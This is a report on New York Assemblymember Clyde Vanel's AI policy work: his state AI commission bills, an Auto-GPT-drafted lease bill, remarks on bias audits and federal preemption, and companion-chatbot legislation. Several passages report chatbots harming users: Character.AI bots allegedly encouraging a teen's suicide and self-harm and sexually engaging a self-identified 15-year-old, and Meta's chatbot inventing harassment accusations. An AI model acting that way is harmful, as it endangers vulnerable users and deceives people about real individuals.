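# Clyde Vanel's public remarks on AI oversight, hearings and state-level regulation

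## Vanel's role in Albany and his proposed state commission on AI

Clyde Vanel is a Democrat who represents a Queens district in the New York State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature. He has sponsored bills on artificial intelligence since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They include a bill to create a temporary commission to study how the state should regulate AI, and the licensing act, which would require state licenses for high-risk AI systems (those whose use or capabilities could seriously harm people). In interviews, hearings and policy panels, he has also discussed how far a state should go in overseeing AI and how to protect consumers without driving away the companies that build it.

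Vanel won his Assembly seat on November 8, 2016. *Clyde Vanel*, a profile by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, lists him as chair of the Assembly's Committee on Banks and its Subcommittee on Internet and New Technology. He also practices intellectual property and business law at his own firm, runs a trademark-filing website and belongs to the MIT AI Policy Forum. At Boston University's law school, he was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Science & Technology Law*. His background as a technology lawyer and business owner may help explain why his commission bills paired questions about harm with one about how regulation would affect industry.

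### How a bill moves through Albany

A New York bill starts with a sponsor in one house, and a second legislator often introduces the same text in the other as a companion bill. Each version goes to a standing committee, which can amend it, send it on or let it die. Both houses must pass the same text before the governor can sign or veto it, and a signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. The governor can also bargain before signing. When industry groups were lobbying Governor Kathy Hochul against several technology bills, Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025) reported that she might ask for changes in exchange for her signature. The Legislature usually makes the agreed changes in a second law, called a chapter amendment. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, though legislators rarely try.

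A subcommittee chair has little formal power over AI legislation. Vanel can draw attention to a subject, take part in hearings, question witnesses and sponsor bills, but AI bills do not have to pass through his subcommittee. His 2023 commission bill followed the usual route. LegiScan's *NY A04969* (2023), a tracking record of the bill, shows it moving from the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee to Ways and Means, then to Rules, then to the floor. The chair of a standing committee, such as the Banks Committee, has real influence over which bills advance, but the Banks Committee deals with finance, and most AI bills go elsewhere.

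### The commission that became law in 2019

The proposal for a state commission on AI dates from the 2017–2018 session, when it was introduced as bill A8821 but did not become law. Vanel introduced it again on January 16, 2019, with 21 co-sponsors from both parties (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A1746C*, 2019). Senator Diane Savino introduced the companion bill, S3971, in February. Both bills would have created a temporary New York State Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Automation Commission to study the subject and report on it.

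The first drafts gave the commission seven subjects, which New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3971B* (2019) sets out in full:

- current New York law on AI, robotics and automation;
- other states' policies, and whether they would work in New York;
- criminal and civil liability when an entity equipped with AI breaks the law;
- effects on employment in the state;
- effects on how people and companies acquire and disclose confidential information;
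- possible restrictions on the use of AI in weapons;
- the likely effect on the technology industry of any regulation the commission proposed.

Washington runs the military, but states regulate their police and the weapons that private citizens own. The last item matters more for understanding Vanel, because it would have made the commission weigh the cost to industry of its own recommendations before sending them to anyone. During the session the sponsors added an eighth subject, government's own uses of AI, which appears in the final text in LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

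They also enlarged the commission from 11 seats to 13. Governor Andrew Cuomo would appoint five members, the largest bloc but not a majority. According to Newsday, Senate Majority Leader Andrea Stewart-Cousins and Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie would appoint two each, and the Republican leaders John Flanagan and Brian Kolb one each. The two seats added during the session belonged to the chancellors of the state and city university systems. The bill divided the seats by appointing office and not by profession, so the appointing officials would decide whether the commission included an engineer, a union representative or an ethicist.

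That mix was central to why Vanel wanted a commission. He wanted people from industry, universities, policy and ethics to work out guardrails together before legislators wrote binding rules. When Cuomo signed the bill, his office similarly said, in an announcement carried by the Lansing Star, that the commission would meet with groups from business, nonprofits, universities and government, then send a final report to the governor and legislative leaders. In the same announcement, Vanel emphasized leadership in new technology, calling it "very important for our state and country to lead."

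Cuomo signed the measure on July 24, 2019, according to a summary by the employment law firm Littler. It became Chapter 110 of that year's laws. Because he signed the Senate version, the law bears Savino's bill number, S3971, and the Legislature's records list Vanel's A1746-C as signed through that bill.

It is unclear whether the commission ever met, and no final report from it is known. Indirect evidence suggests that it accomplished little. In February 2023 Vanel introduced a bill to create a commission with the same name, number of seats and eight subjects. If the first commission had delivered a thorough report, the new bill would probably have built on it, or at least covered some different subjects. This evidence isn't conclusive, because generative AI had changed the field between the two bills, and a legislator could reasonably have wanted a second look even after a successful first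 one.

### The 2023 bill and its veto

The sponsors of the new bill, A4969, included Crystal Peoples-Stokes, a Democrat, and Jacob Blumencranz, a Republican. The Assembly passed it 145–0 on May 30, 2023, and the Senate passed it 62–0 on June 8, after substituting it for its own version. According to the sponsor memo for the Senate version, in New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S6402* (2023), the commission's members would work without pay and could hold hearings before they reported.

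The commission could only study and recommend. Any rules would still have needed their own bill, passed by both houses and signed by the governor. Some press coverage made the commission sound more powerful. Brooklyn Eagle's *Governor’s panel to decide what role AI will have in New York* (2023) described an expert panel that would decide how to regulate the technology. The article also mentioned a housing bill that Vanel had drafted with the help of AI.

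At least seven other states and Puerto Rico had approved AI studies of some kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Kathy Hochul Vetoes Bill Forming AI Study Commission* (2023). New York's commission would have finished its work by the end of 2024. The bill did not reach Hochul until November 13, five months after the Senate vote, and she vetoed it on November 17.

Hochul probably vetoed the bill to save money. That month she issued a single veto message for 32 bills that would have created commissions, task forces and offices or required studies and reports. City & State's *On commissions and task forces, Hochul again issues dozens of vetoes* (2023) quotes the message at length. Hochul wrote that she shared the Legislature's interest in the problems, but that the bills would together cost $35 million, which the state's financial plan had no room for, and would burden agency staff. She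 wanted legislators to propose such bodies in the budget. In the meantime, agencies were to pursue the bills' goals as far as their existing resources allowed.

City & State does not mention the AI commission, so its place among the 32 is an inference, though the veto memo numbers support it. The commission bill, A4969, received memo 51. Two bills that City & State does place in the group received nearby numbers on the same day. The bill for a task force on Black youth suicide prevention received memo 40, according to Plural Policy's *A 1510* (2023), and the bill for a report on agencies' climate spending received memo 39, according to Plural Policy's *A 1191* (2023).

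Patrick Orecki of the Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog, partly supported the budget argument. He told City & State that a governor has good reason to veto unbudgeted costs in the middle of a fiscal year, and he faulted legislators for passing bills without realistic cost estimates. But he said at least one bill in the group should have cost nothing extra. Hochul gave no figure for any individual bill. The average was about $1.1 million per bill, which seems high for a panel of 13 unpaid people, although they would have needed staff and someone to organize the hearings.

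The veto of A4969 also fits Hochul's habit of rejecting similar bills, which has little to do with AI, so it would be a mistake to read it as a judgment on AI regulation or on Vanel. She vetoed a group of such bills in 2022, and New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill Hochul Vetoed in 2022* (2023) reports that she cited a combined cost of $40 million, overstretched agencies and, in some cases, needless bureaucracy. In 2024 she vetoed 29 more, which would have cost an estimated $24 million. Capitol Pressroom's *Hochul nixes 29 task forces, commissions, reports* (2024) was skeptical of the explanation, noting that she had found tens of millions of dollars earlier that year for unexpected transit costs. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise (2025) reported another round of vetoes the following December.

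Hochul's limited control over the commission may have mattered as much as its cost. Bloomberg Law observed that New York governors tend to dislike studies by bodies they do not direct, and Hochul would have appointed only five of the commission's 13 members. Both explanations could be true, because funding a commission through the budget gives a governor a say over whether it exists and how large it is, while a separate bill reaches her with the design already set.

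A commission can also give legislators a respectable reason to delay, and an AI study can go out of date while the commission is still writing it. Vanel's timetable would have limited these risks fairly well. A report at the end of 2024 would have arrived about six months before the Legislature passed the RAISE Act, New York's law on developers of the largest AI models. Legislators could have used the report without delaying any legislation.

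A4969 had received far more than the two-thirds vote an override requires, but the Assembly tabled the vetoed bill the same day. Some sponsors had succeeded through the budget instead. City & State reports that a museum study Hochul vetoed in 2022 was included in the next year's final budget, while a commission on affordable housing was in both houses' proposals but was later dropped. Vanel tried another stand-alone bill, reintroducing the commission on March 20, 2024, as A9559, whose text LegiPlex (2024) reproduces. Smith & Moses' *A9559*, a bill-tracking page, lists it as still in the Science and Technology Committee.

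### The research center at Binghamton

Two years later, on November 10, 2026, Hochul launched a different kind of state-backed body to examine AI, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. She had announced it that January, when SUNY (2026), the state university system, reported its funding as a $30 million gift from donors led by the Binghamton alumnus Tom Secunda and $25 million from the state.

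According to FingerLakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), more than 80 scientists will take part while staying at their own institutions. They will use computers from Empire AI, the state's $500 million public-private computing program. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University are the interim directors. The center's main job is to test the most advanced AI models independently of the companies that make them. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that researchers will check, among other things, whether people can manipulate a system and whether it can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. At the launch, Hochul argued that too much was at stake for the state to rely on the companies' own assurances.

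There is no evidence that Vanel's bills led to the center, and his proposed commission would do different work. It was to be a temporary panel of appointees who would consider questions of law and policy and report to the governor and the Legislature. The center uses scientific methods to study AI systems directly, and it will develop measurements and standards that others can use. Both are intended to give officials independent evidence. The center can tell legislators whether a model leaks private data or helps with something dangerous. It is less suited to deciding who should pay when an AI system causes harm or what the state should do for workers whose jobs AI replaces, both of which Vanel wanted his commission to consider.

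## Interviews and talks on innovation, harm and who should regulate

In May 2023, while the Assembly was considering his commission bill, Vanel introduced a bill that a computer program had largely written. A6896 would have required landlords to give tenants a copy of their lease within 30 days of a written request. He discussed it that October in the City & State interview *AI can be used to provide better services for New Yorkers*. The interview is a good guide to his positions, but the magazine edited his answers for length and clarity and may have cut some of his caveats.

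### The lease bill that Auto-GPT drafted

Vanel's office used Auto-GPT, a program that directs a chatbot's language model through a long task step by step with little supervision. The prompt was deliberately broad. His legislative director, Tyler Fritzhand, told Fast Company that the office asked the program to research New York law, find a gap, and write a bill to fill it and a memo justifying the bill. According to Gizmodo's *NY Lawmaker Uses AI to Write Housing Bill*, the program ran for a few hours, cost a few dollars and produced several bills. One dealt with loopholes in the state's gun laws, which Fritzhand thought too wonky.

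The result amazed Vanel. In the October interview he said the program had found a gap that was "not on the internet or anywhere," though he could hardly have known that. When the bill first drew attention, he gave a different account in City & State's *New York Assembly member claims to have introduced the first bill*, saying that the program had "scoured the internet." He was also unsure whether it had taken the idea from other states' laws. If it had, Auto-GPT had done useful legal research, which is less remarkable than spotting a problem nobody had written about.

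Gizmodo reprinted the bill's "AI disclosure," which said that AI had researched and written the bill and its memo, and that people had checked the accuracy and refined the language. Vanel's office promised to put the same notice on every bill that AI researched and drafted "without significant human intervention." Vanel later described a larger human role. In October he called the bill "co-written," and in a talk at New York University early the next year he agreed with the host's suggestion that he had overseen the research and drafting at every stage. The disclosure is probably more reliable, because his office wrote it for the bill itself. Auto-GPT came up with the idea and did most of the drafting, and his staff chose a draft and edited it.

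Some of his colleagues objected that voters elect people, not computer programs, to write bills. Others criticized the bill's substance, and the press was harsher on that point. Gizmodo pointed out that the bill would apply only to landlords who had a copy of the lease, would let tenants request a copy only twice a year, and had no means of enforcement. Tenant advocates and lawyers told The New York Times that few people in their field were worried about access to leases. Vanel's office reportedly knew this, but thought the program had identified something others had missed.

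Vanel replied that he doesn't write bills without a word processor either, and that people had stayed at the center of the work. "Even if someone gives you a bill from Mars," he told City & State, it still has to get past both houses and the governor. He said he did not accept ready-made bills from outside groups, and that legislators who did had little reason to complain about ChatGPT.

This is a good answer to the complaint about who writes the laws. Legislators are responsible for what they introduce, whoever drafted it, and elected officials cast the final vote. But it doesn't make the lease bill any more useful. Open States' *A 6896* (2023) shows the bill went to the Assembly's housing committee in May 2023 and again in January 2024, with no votes recorded. Vanel still wanted it to pass, and he introduced the same proposal in March 2025 as A6511, listed in LegiPlex's *Clyde Vanel 2025-2026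 Regular Session*.

He also ran the experiment to learn what the technology might do to other people's jobs. He said at NYU that until then he had thought a lawmaker's job was immune. As an example of how not to use the technology, he described a New York lawyer who had filed an AI-written memo without checking it. The memo cited sources that did not exist, and Vanel called that "pure lazy."

### Access to AI and who pays for it

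The NYU talk was a public conversation with Marc Beckman, who teaches there and hosts the podcast Some Future Day. NYU posted it as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on August 20, but it took place early that year, since Vanel mentioned a special congressional election then under way. The rough transcript sometimes runs an audience member's question and Vanel's answer together under Vanel's name, so the reader has to judge from context who is speaking. Still, it records him thinking aloud at length, including when he had no answer.

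Vanel began by saying that the state should protect New Yorkers from AI's harms and "embrace all the benefits." Much of what he said about the benefits concerned who would get them. He noted that some New Yorkers still lacked good broadband and said they would fall behind faster if other communities were learning to build advanced AI. He therefore wanted schools to teach students to use generative AI early, and compared a ban to forbidding calculators and making everyone do long division by hand. He said he was working with New York City's education department on access. His enthusiasm for AI comes partly from a concern about inequality, which also makes him wary of rules that would keep AI out of public schools while some private schools adopted it.

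Vanel raised the same concern when a professor asked about AI companies copying material from websites. An intellectual property lawyer, he said he didn't know how the courts would rule. He expected business deals to settle the matter, much as paid streaming had done more than lawsuits or regulation to replace Napster, the file-sharing service of his student days. But if AI companies had to pay publishers, he said, they would pass on the cost and fewer people could afford their products.

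### Bias in mortgages and other decisions

When Beckman asked about doomsday, Vanel soon turned to algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of a group by software that makes or shapes decisions about people. He said he was already dealing with it. He asked the audience to imagine applying for a mortgage online instead of sitting down with a local banker, and to suppose that the bank approved Beckman more often than him, or turned down women more often than men. Vanel said the government could do something about it if a banker had made the decisions, but he asked what would happen if the bank said that "the software did it."

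Fair-lending law has no exemption for software, so the bank's excuse may matter less than the difficulty of proving discrimination. An applicant whom the bank rejects online sees only her own result, and the bank may not have checked how the program treated anyone else.

Vanel proposed periodic audits of the software's results to check whether it treated some groups worse. Audits suit the mortgage case well because a pattern that no single applicant can see may show up across thousands of applications. He said that New York City already had a law on such bias (it covers hiring software, not mortgages) and that he was working on a state bill. He didn't say who would conduct the audits, how large a difference between groups would count as discrimination, or what would happen to a bank that failed.

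His other remedy was "data diversity," a phrase he said he might have just made up. Developers would train their software on data that included enough people of different kinds. While visiting China with a delegation, he saw a government kiosk with facial recognition fail to detect a colleague, also a person of color, as a human being. Vanel said the software in self-driving cars was also less likely to recognize people with dark skin.

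More varied training data would help with those failures, where the system was trained on too few faces like his colleague's, but it would help less with mortgages. A lender's past decisions might include plenty of Black applicants and still reflect decades of unfair rejections, and software trained on them could repeat the pattern. Beckman raised this problem when he asked what to do about discrimination already present in old material. Vanel's answer began with audits, which is the right place to start because an audit can catch a bad result whatever caused it.

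### Where to put a notice in a robocall

Vanel was less sure what to do about AI in political messages. About a month before the talk, voters had received a robocall that used a fake of President Joe Biden's voice to tell them not to vote. He wanted to stop that kind of deception and mentioned laws, watermarks and notices as possible tools.

He then raised a harder case, in which New York's mayor, Eric Adams, had used AI to record public-service robocalls in languages he did not speak. Vanel thought this was a good thing, but some listeners came away believing the mayor spoke Spanish. Vanel declined to say whether the law should require a notice there too. He put the question to the audience and said he was still wrestling with it. He was also unsure where a notice would go. People may hang up before they hear one at the end of a call, and callers pay by the length of the call, so a long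 notice costs them money. He also wondered whether legislators should write the wording themselves.

His bill on the subject, A3327, leaves most of this open. It would require anyone who uses an AI system to hold a human-like conversation in a political call, email or other message to tell the recipient so "by reasonable means." An earlier version, A9103, used the same phrase, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. This flexible standard avoids requiring the same script for calls and emails, but a campaign could reasonably ask whether a notice at the end of a call was enough. The bill also seems not to cover either of the robocalls Vanel discussed, because a recording does not hold a conversation. The New York State Senate (2025) listed A3327 as being in the Assembly's election law committee.

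Another of his bills, A235, deals with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. The bill, listed by the New York State Senate as *An Act to amend the general business law*, would require the companies behind image, video and audio generators to take reasonable steps to stop users from creating unauthorized depictions of public officials. That could have prevented the fake Biden call, while presumably still allowing Adams to imitate himself. The libertarian Reason Foundation objects on First Amendment grounds in *New York’s proposed political deepfake ban suppresses speech*. The objection has force, because preventing a generator from depicting an official will block satire as well as fraud. New York had already chosen a milder approach in its 2024 budget law, which bars political deepfakes only if they lack a disclaimer, according to MultiState's *New York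 AI Policy Overview* (2024).

Vanel has also proposed a notice for generative AI in general. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker wants AI disclosure after chatbot false claims* reported that he announced a bill requiring these systems to warn users that their output may be false, after Meta's chatbot made up sexual harassment accusations against New York legislators. A 2025 version, A3411, would put the warning on the system's screen, where it is much easier to place than in a phone call. LegiPlex's *Clyde Vanel Authored & Sponsored Legislation* shows that the bill passed committee twice that spring.

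### "I can't say definitely no"

Beckman also asked whether AI might destroy society and whether people should "put the brakes on it." Vanel answered "yes and no," saying he did not think the world was at that point. But when he asked himself whether robots would one day kill people, he said, "I can't say definitely no. Maybe."

Vanel worried about machines that program themselves, which he was sure would come. He described a school in his district where students were working with a large company on machine learning, in which software learns from data without a person writing out every rule. He called this "great but dangerous." Students training a model are a long way from an AI system that redesigns itself, and Vanel moved between the two rather quickly. Still, the example is not essential to his main point, which was that developers should build limits on harm into AI systems before the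 systems could rewrite their own programs.

Vanel did not say how developers would do this, and it is a hard technical problem. A limit is of little use if the system can remove it, or if it works in tests and fails elsewhere. Vanel compared it to the ethical limits society puts on cloning and genetic testing, but those are rules for scientists. A legislature can forbid a company to build something, or require it to get permission first, without knowing how to build a safe version. His licensing act, which he seemed to have in mind when he mentioned high-risk AI, takes that approach.

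### Should Washington or Albany go first?

Vanel made his best-known argument about federalism when a student asked how to prevent another Cambridge Analytica, the scandal over the political use of Facebook users' data. He talked about the European Union's privacy law and a similar one in California, then said that the federal government needed to lead. He warned that if California and New York each had their own rules, the result would be "a patchwork of regulations" that could hold back technology in the United States. He also said that if the federal government could not lead, states could show it where to go "because we're more nimble."

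He did not apply the patchwork warning to AI, though the same reasoning could easily apply. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that state and federal governments both had a role in AI, but added, "I don't know how fast Congress can move on this type of stuff." He noted that the president had issued executive orders to federal agencies and said the states were trying to work out the rest.

Someone can want the federal government to lead and the states to go first if the state laws are trial runs. A state passes a law, Congress sees what works and adopts a national version, and companies then have one set of rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, recommended something close to this for AI. It suggested Congress begin with limited measures, with national security an obvious subject, and saw value in letting states experiment with transparency rules in the near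 term. It thought blocking state laws across the board was probably unnecessary for now.

The plan depends on Congress eventually acting. Until it does, every state that moves early adds to the patchwork of laws that worried Vanel. On privacy, he had a partial answer. He thought California had tried to regulate the whole internet, and he wanted New York to start with a law centered on New York. This would make it less likely that one state set the rules for everyone, but a company with customers across the country could still face 50 laws.

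At NYU, he also did not say what should happen to New York's laws once Congress acts. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or it can override their laws (preemption). A minimum would let New York keep stronger protections, but companies would still have to follow different rules in different states. Preemption would give them one set of rules, possibly weaker than New York's. His warning about a patchwork supports preemption, while his praise for nimble states supports letting them continue to legislate.

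Beckman pressed him on the burden of regulation at every level of government. He argued that uncertainty about cryptocurrency rules had driven investors and skilled workers overseas, and that expensive licenses made it hard for newcomers to start. Vanel replied that most of the industry wanted good regulation and that finding the right balance was "the core of what we do." He called the process "iterative" because legislators make rules, see how they work and revise them. He said people had complained about New York's cryptocurrency rules from 2015 to 2017, but things were different by 2023, partly because the state had changed its approach. "We're not Wyoming," he said, adding that New York would always have more rules than some places.

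The cryptocurrency example shows that a state can regulate a new technology early and adjust later. It is weaker evidence that the rules did little damage, because the startups that gave up or went elsewhere are no longer in the state to object. A process that suits one state can also be hard on a company that operates in all 50, which would have to keep adapting if every legislature kept revising its AI laws.

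### Congress and state AI laws since 2025

In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation in a budget bill. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, defended it, saying the country needed a national standard. WAMC's *Federal GOP-led measure could block New York from implementing AI regulations* (2025) reported that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez warned the moratorium would wipe out New York legislation, including a proposal on companion chatbots by Vanel and state Senator Kristen Gonzalez.

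Vanel opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws. He was one of 56 New York lawmakers, all Democrats, who signed a letter that Gonzalez organized, according to City & State's *NY lawmakers ask House GOP not to block AI regulations* (2025). He does not appear to have commented separately on the 2025 attempts to block state AI laws, so the letter is the best evidence of his view, though the words are not his own. In *Senator Kristen Gonzalez' Joint Elected Letter Opposing the Federal Moratorium* (Gonzalez, Otis and Krueger, 2025), the signers asked Republican leaders to remove the moratorium and work with state legislatures on a comprehensive federal law, "using successful state and local legislation as a model." Vanel had said something very similar about privacy. Signing the letter was consistent with worrying about a patchwork of state laws, because the moratorium would have stopped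 the states from regulating without replacing their rules with federal ones.

The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025 (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*), by a vote of 99–1 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *280 state lawmakers urge opposition to AI law preemption in the NDAA*). The consumer group Public Citizen had counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption*). That November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill. President Donald Trump complained the same month of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes," and in December he signed an executive order aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Vanel had also used the word "patchwork," but he wanted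 federal leadership partly to protect people's data, and he saw early state action as a way to get it.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

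By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced AI models, and none of them would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go:

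- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

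The SAFE AI Act also addresses the development that Vanel worried about at NYU. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Any of the three bills would give Vanel some of the federal leadership he asked for and leave New York free to go further, but none would end the patchwork of state laws. None has become law, and their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them because the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The White House is moving faster than Congress, as it was when Vanel spoke at NYU. Its SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

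## Hearings and panels on workers, consumers and companion chatbots

Assembly committees hold public hearings to gather information, often before anyone has decided what a bill should contain. Witnesses usually get about five minutes each and then take questions from legislators, who do not vote on bills at these hearings.

Legislators' questions at a hearing are weak evidence of what they believe. They may ask to test a witness's argument, to get a fact on the record, or to learn the answer. Prepared statements are better evidence, because legislators have had time to choose the words and colleagues can hold them to what they said.

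The New York State Assembly page for Vanel's subcommittee lists notices for four relevant hearings, each held one to two weeks after its notice was posted. Larger standing committees convened the hearings, not the subcommittee. The Science and Technology Committee took part in all four, which may be why they appear on the page. Vanel spoke at the first hearing, which was on AI and the workforce. It is unclear whether he attended the other three.

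### Toll booths and the workforce

The Labor Committee and the Science and Technology Committee held the workforce hearing on October 19, 2023 (Walker, 2023), to examine AI's effects on current jobs and on the future of work in New York.

According to City & State's *Experts to lawmakers*, Vanel mused about which state jobs AI might replace. He recalled driving through toll booths, where "we used to have to pay people," and said AI had since replaced that process. The example fits AI only loosely, since electronic tolling depends mostly on transponders and cameras, but it shows that he was thinking about public employees as well as private ones. He didn't say whether the change had been good or bad, or what the state owed the toll collectors.

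Most of the testimony concerned employers using software to manage people who still have jobs. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said work was easiest to monitor when it was easy to count. He described Amazon warehouses where handheld scanners assign workers tasks almost second by second and track their speed. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified about bias and inaccuracy in hiring software (EPIC, 2023).

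The unions asked for safeguards on AI rather than a ban. Christopher Ford of the Public Employees Federation called AI a good tool when people used it properly. He thought the state could automate some decisions, including ones about unemployment insurance and people on parole, if a human always supervised. Josh Kellerman of the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union wanted employers to notify workers before introducing AI, give them a say in whether to adopt it, and let them see the data it collected about them. He doubted that companies would retrain people for new technology, since they already invested so little in training.

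Kellerman's point about training is the most relevant to Vanel's example, because training might help a toll collector whose job has gone, while limits on monitoring would not. Ford also told the hearing that a task force with unions, employers and academics would be an important step. WENY's *Artificial intelligence impacts on workplaces in New York* reported that a bill to create one was waiting for the governor. This was apparently Vanel's commission bill, which Hochul vetoed four weeks later.

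### Banking, consumer protection and insurance

The second hearing, on financial technology, was set for March 7, 2024. Its notice, the New York State Assembly's *Impact of financial technology (FinTech)* (2024), named companies such as Venmo and PayPal. The Banks Committee and the Science and Technology Committee planned to examine the services these companies offered, their effect on people with little access to banks, and whether they received enough oversight. The notice did not mention AI. Pamela Hunter chaired the Banks Committee at the time; Vanel became its chair later.

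On September 20, 2024, the Consumer Affairs and Protection Committee joined Science and Technology for a hearing on AI and consumers. Members wanted to improve the laws against misleading AI-generated advertising, unlawful use of personal data and discrimination, according to the New York State Assembly's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) on the consumer committee's work. The witnesses included the attorney general's office, AARP, the New York Civil Liberties Union, IBM and the trade group TechNet. They discussed whether the attorney general needed more power over AI, which mattered the following year when legislators had to decide who would enforce a law on chatbots. The report does not name the members who attended, and Vanel did not sit on the consumer committee.

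The fourth hearing, on December 16, 2025, concerned insurers that use AI to decide whom to cover and what to charge. The Insurance Committee and the Science and Technology Committee convened it, and only invited witnesses could speak. According to the New York State Assembly's notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in the Underwriting and Pricing of Insurance* (2025), AI might make decisions faster and more accurate, but it might also repeat old biases with too little human oversight. An insurer's software could treat groups unequally, much as the bank's does in Vanel's mortgage example. The notice doesn't mention Vanel, though, and its presence on his subcommittee's page is not evidence that he would extend his audit proposal to insurance.

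### Testing Character.AI

Early in 2025, Vanel said he was drafting a bill to make companies liable when their chatbots harm minors, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker targets companion chatbots to protect teens*. Companion chatbots are designed to keep up a continuing, human-like relationship with their users. Vanel was responding to two lawsuits against Character.AI, a service that lets users choose or create a character to talk to. One alleged that its chatbot had prompted a 14-year-old boy in Florida to kill himself. In the other, two Texas families alleged that its chatbots had led a 9-year-old into sexualized behavior and encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm.

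Vanel said the characters could be "so realistic that our youth think they are dealing with a real person." His office tried the technology, as it had with Auto-GPT. Someone posing as a 15-year-old found that a chatbot would hold sexual conversations even after acknowledging the user's age. The chatbot did not promote self-harm.

An informal test like this can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Character.AI told Pluribus News that it offered users under 18 a narrower set of characters and filtered out those related to sensitive subjects. It is unclear whether the tester's account was registered to a minor or the tester only claimed to be one in the chat, so some of these protections may not have applied. But a child can also give a false age when signing up, and a chatbot that is later told the child's real age should change its behavior.

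Vanel did not want to get rid of companion chatbots. "These are not all bad," he said, suggesting that they could help lonely older people and even offer some mental health guidance. He wanted to target self-harm, suicide and sexual content.

### What A6767 would have required

Vanel introduced the bill, A6767, on March 13, 2025. Its text, *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (New York State Assembly, 2025), defines a companion as a system that simulates social interaction by remembering past conversations and preferences, asking questions, giving advice and talking about the user's well-being. That definition could easily include a general-purpose chatbot with memory. The bill exempts systems that businesses use only to give customers information, and it protects adults as well as children.

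A company could not offer a companion unless it had a protocol for responding when a user expressed any of the following:

- possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm;
- possible physical harm to others;
- possible financial harm to others.

The protocol had to include a message referring the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. A referral is sensible for someone thinking about suicide and may help someone threatening violence, but it is an odd response to someone planning to empty a relative's bank account. The bill also didn't specify whether a company should warn the intended victim or call the police, which is the hardest question when a user threatens someone else.

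Companies would also have had to tell users that the companion was a computer program, not a human being, and was "unable to feel human emotion." The notice would have had to appear at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that, spoken or in bold capitals of at least 16-point type. In his NYU talk, Vanel had wondered whether legislators should write the wording of AI notices themselves, as he did here.

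The bill included the liability that Vanel had promised, under which people could sue if a violation led them to injure themselves or led someone else to harm them physically or financially. It did not mention the families of users who died, although New York's wrongful-death law would probably let a user's estate sue.

A6767 does not address sexual content, though that was one of Vanel's three targets and the main problem his office had found. A company could have complied with the bill and still allowed the conversation that alarmed his staff.

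On March 25, 2025, the bill cleared three committees and passed the Assembly, according to Open States' *A 6767* (2025). It went to the Senate's Consumer Protection Committee the same day and had gone no further by that December.

### The narrower law in the 2025 budget

By then New York already had a law on AI companions, Article 47 of the General Business Law, which legislators had included in the state budget enacted on May 9, 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), has the same title, the same five section headings and many of the same definitions as Vanel's bill, but it imposes narrower duties.

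The protocol covers only suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and no longer harm to others or financial harm. The law is more explicit than A6767 on suicide in that a company must try to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts as well as respond to them. But the company has to make only "reasonable efforts," a phrase that New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) confirms is in the current law.

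Companies must still tell users that they are not talking to a human, but can choose the wording and type size. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day, though the three-hour reminder remains. This is a reasonable change, because a user who opens an app 20 times a day will soon stop reading a warning in capital letters.

The definition of a companion also changed, and now covers only systems that are designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship and that ask emotional questions without prompting. The law exempts systems that companies primarily design and market for research, technical help or greater efficiency. Even if someone confides in one of those systems every night, its maker could argue that Article 47 does not apply.

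The biggest change was to enforcement. Under Article 47, the attorney general can seek a court order and penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. A public enforcer can act before anyone gets hurt and can investigate a company's practices across all its users. But injured users get none of the penalty money, and they have to claim damages under other laws because Article 47 gives them no right to sue. Vanel got much less than he wanted on his original aim of making companies liable for the harm they caused.

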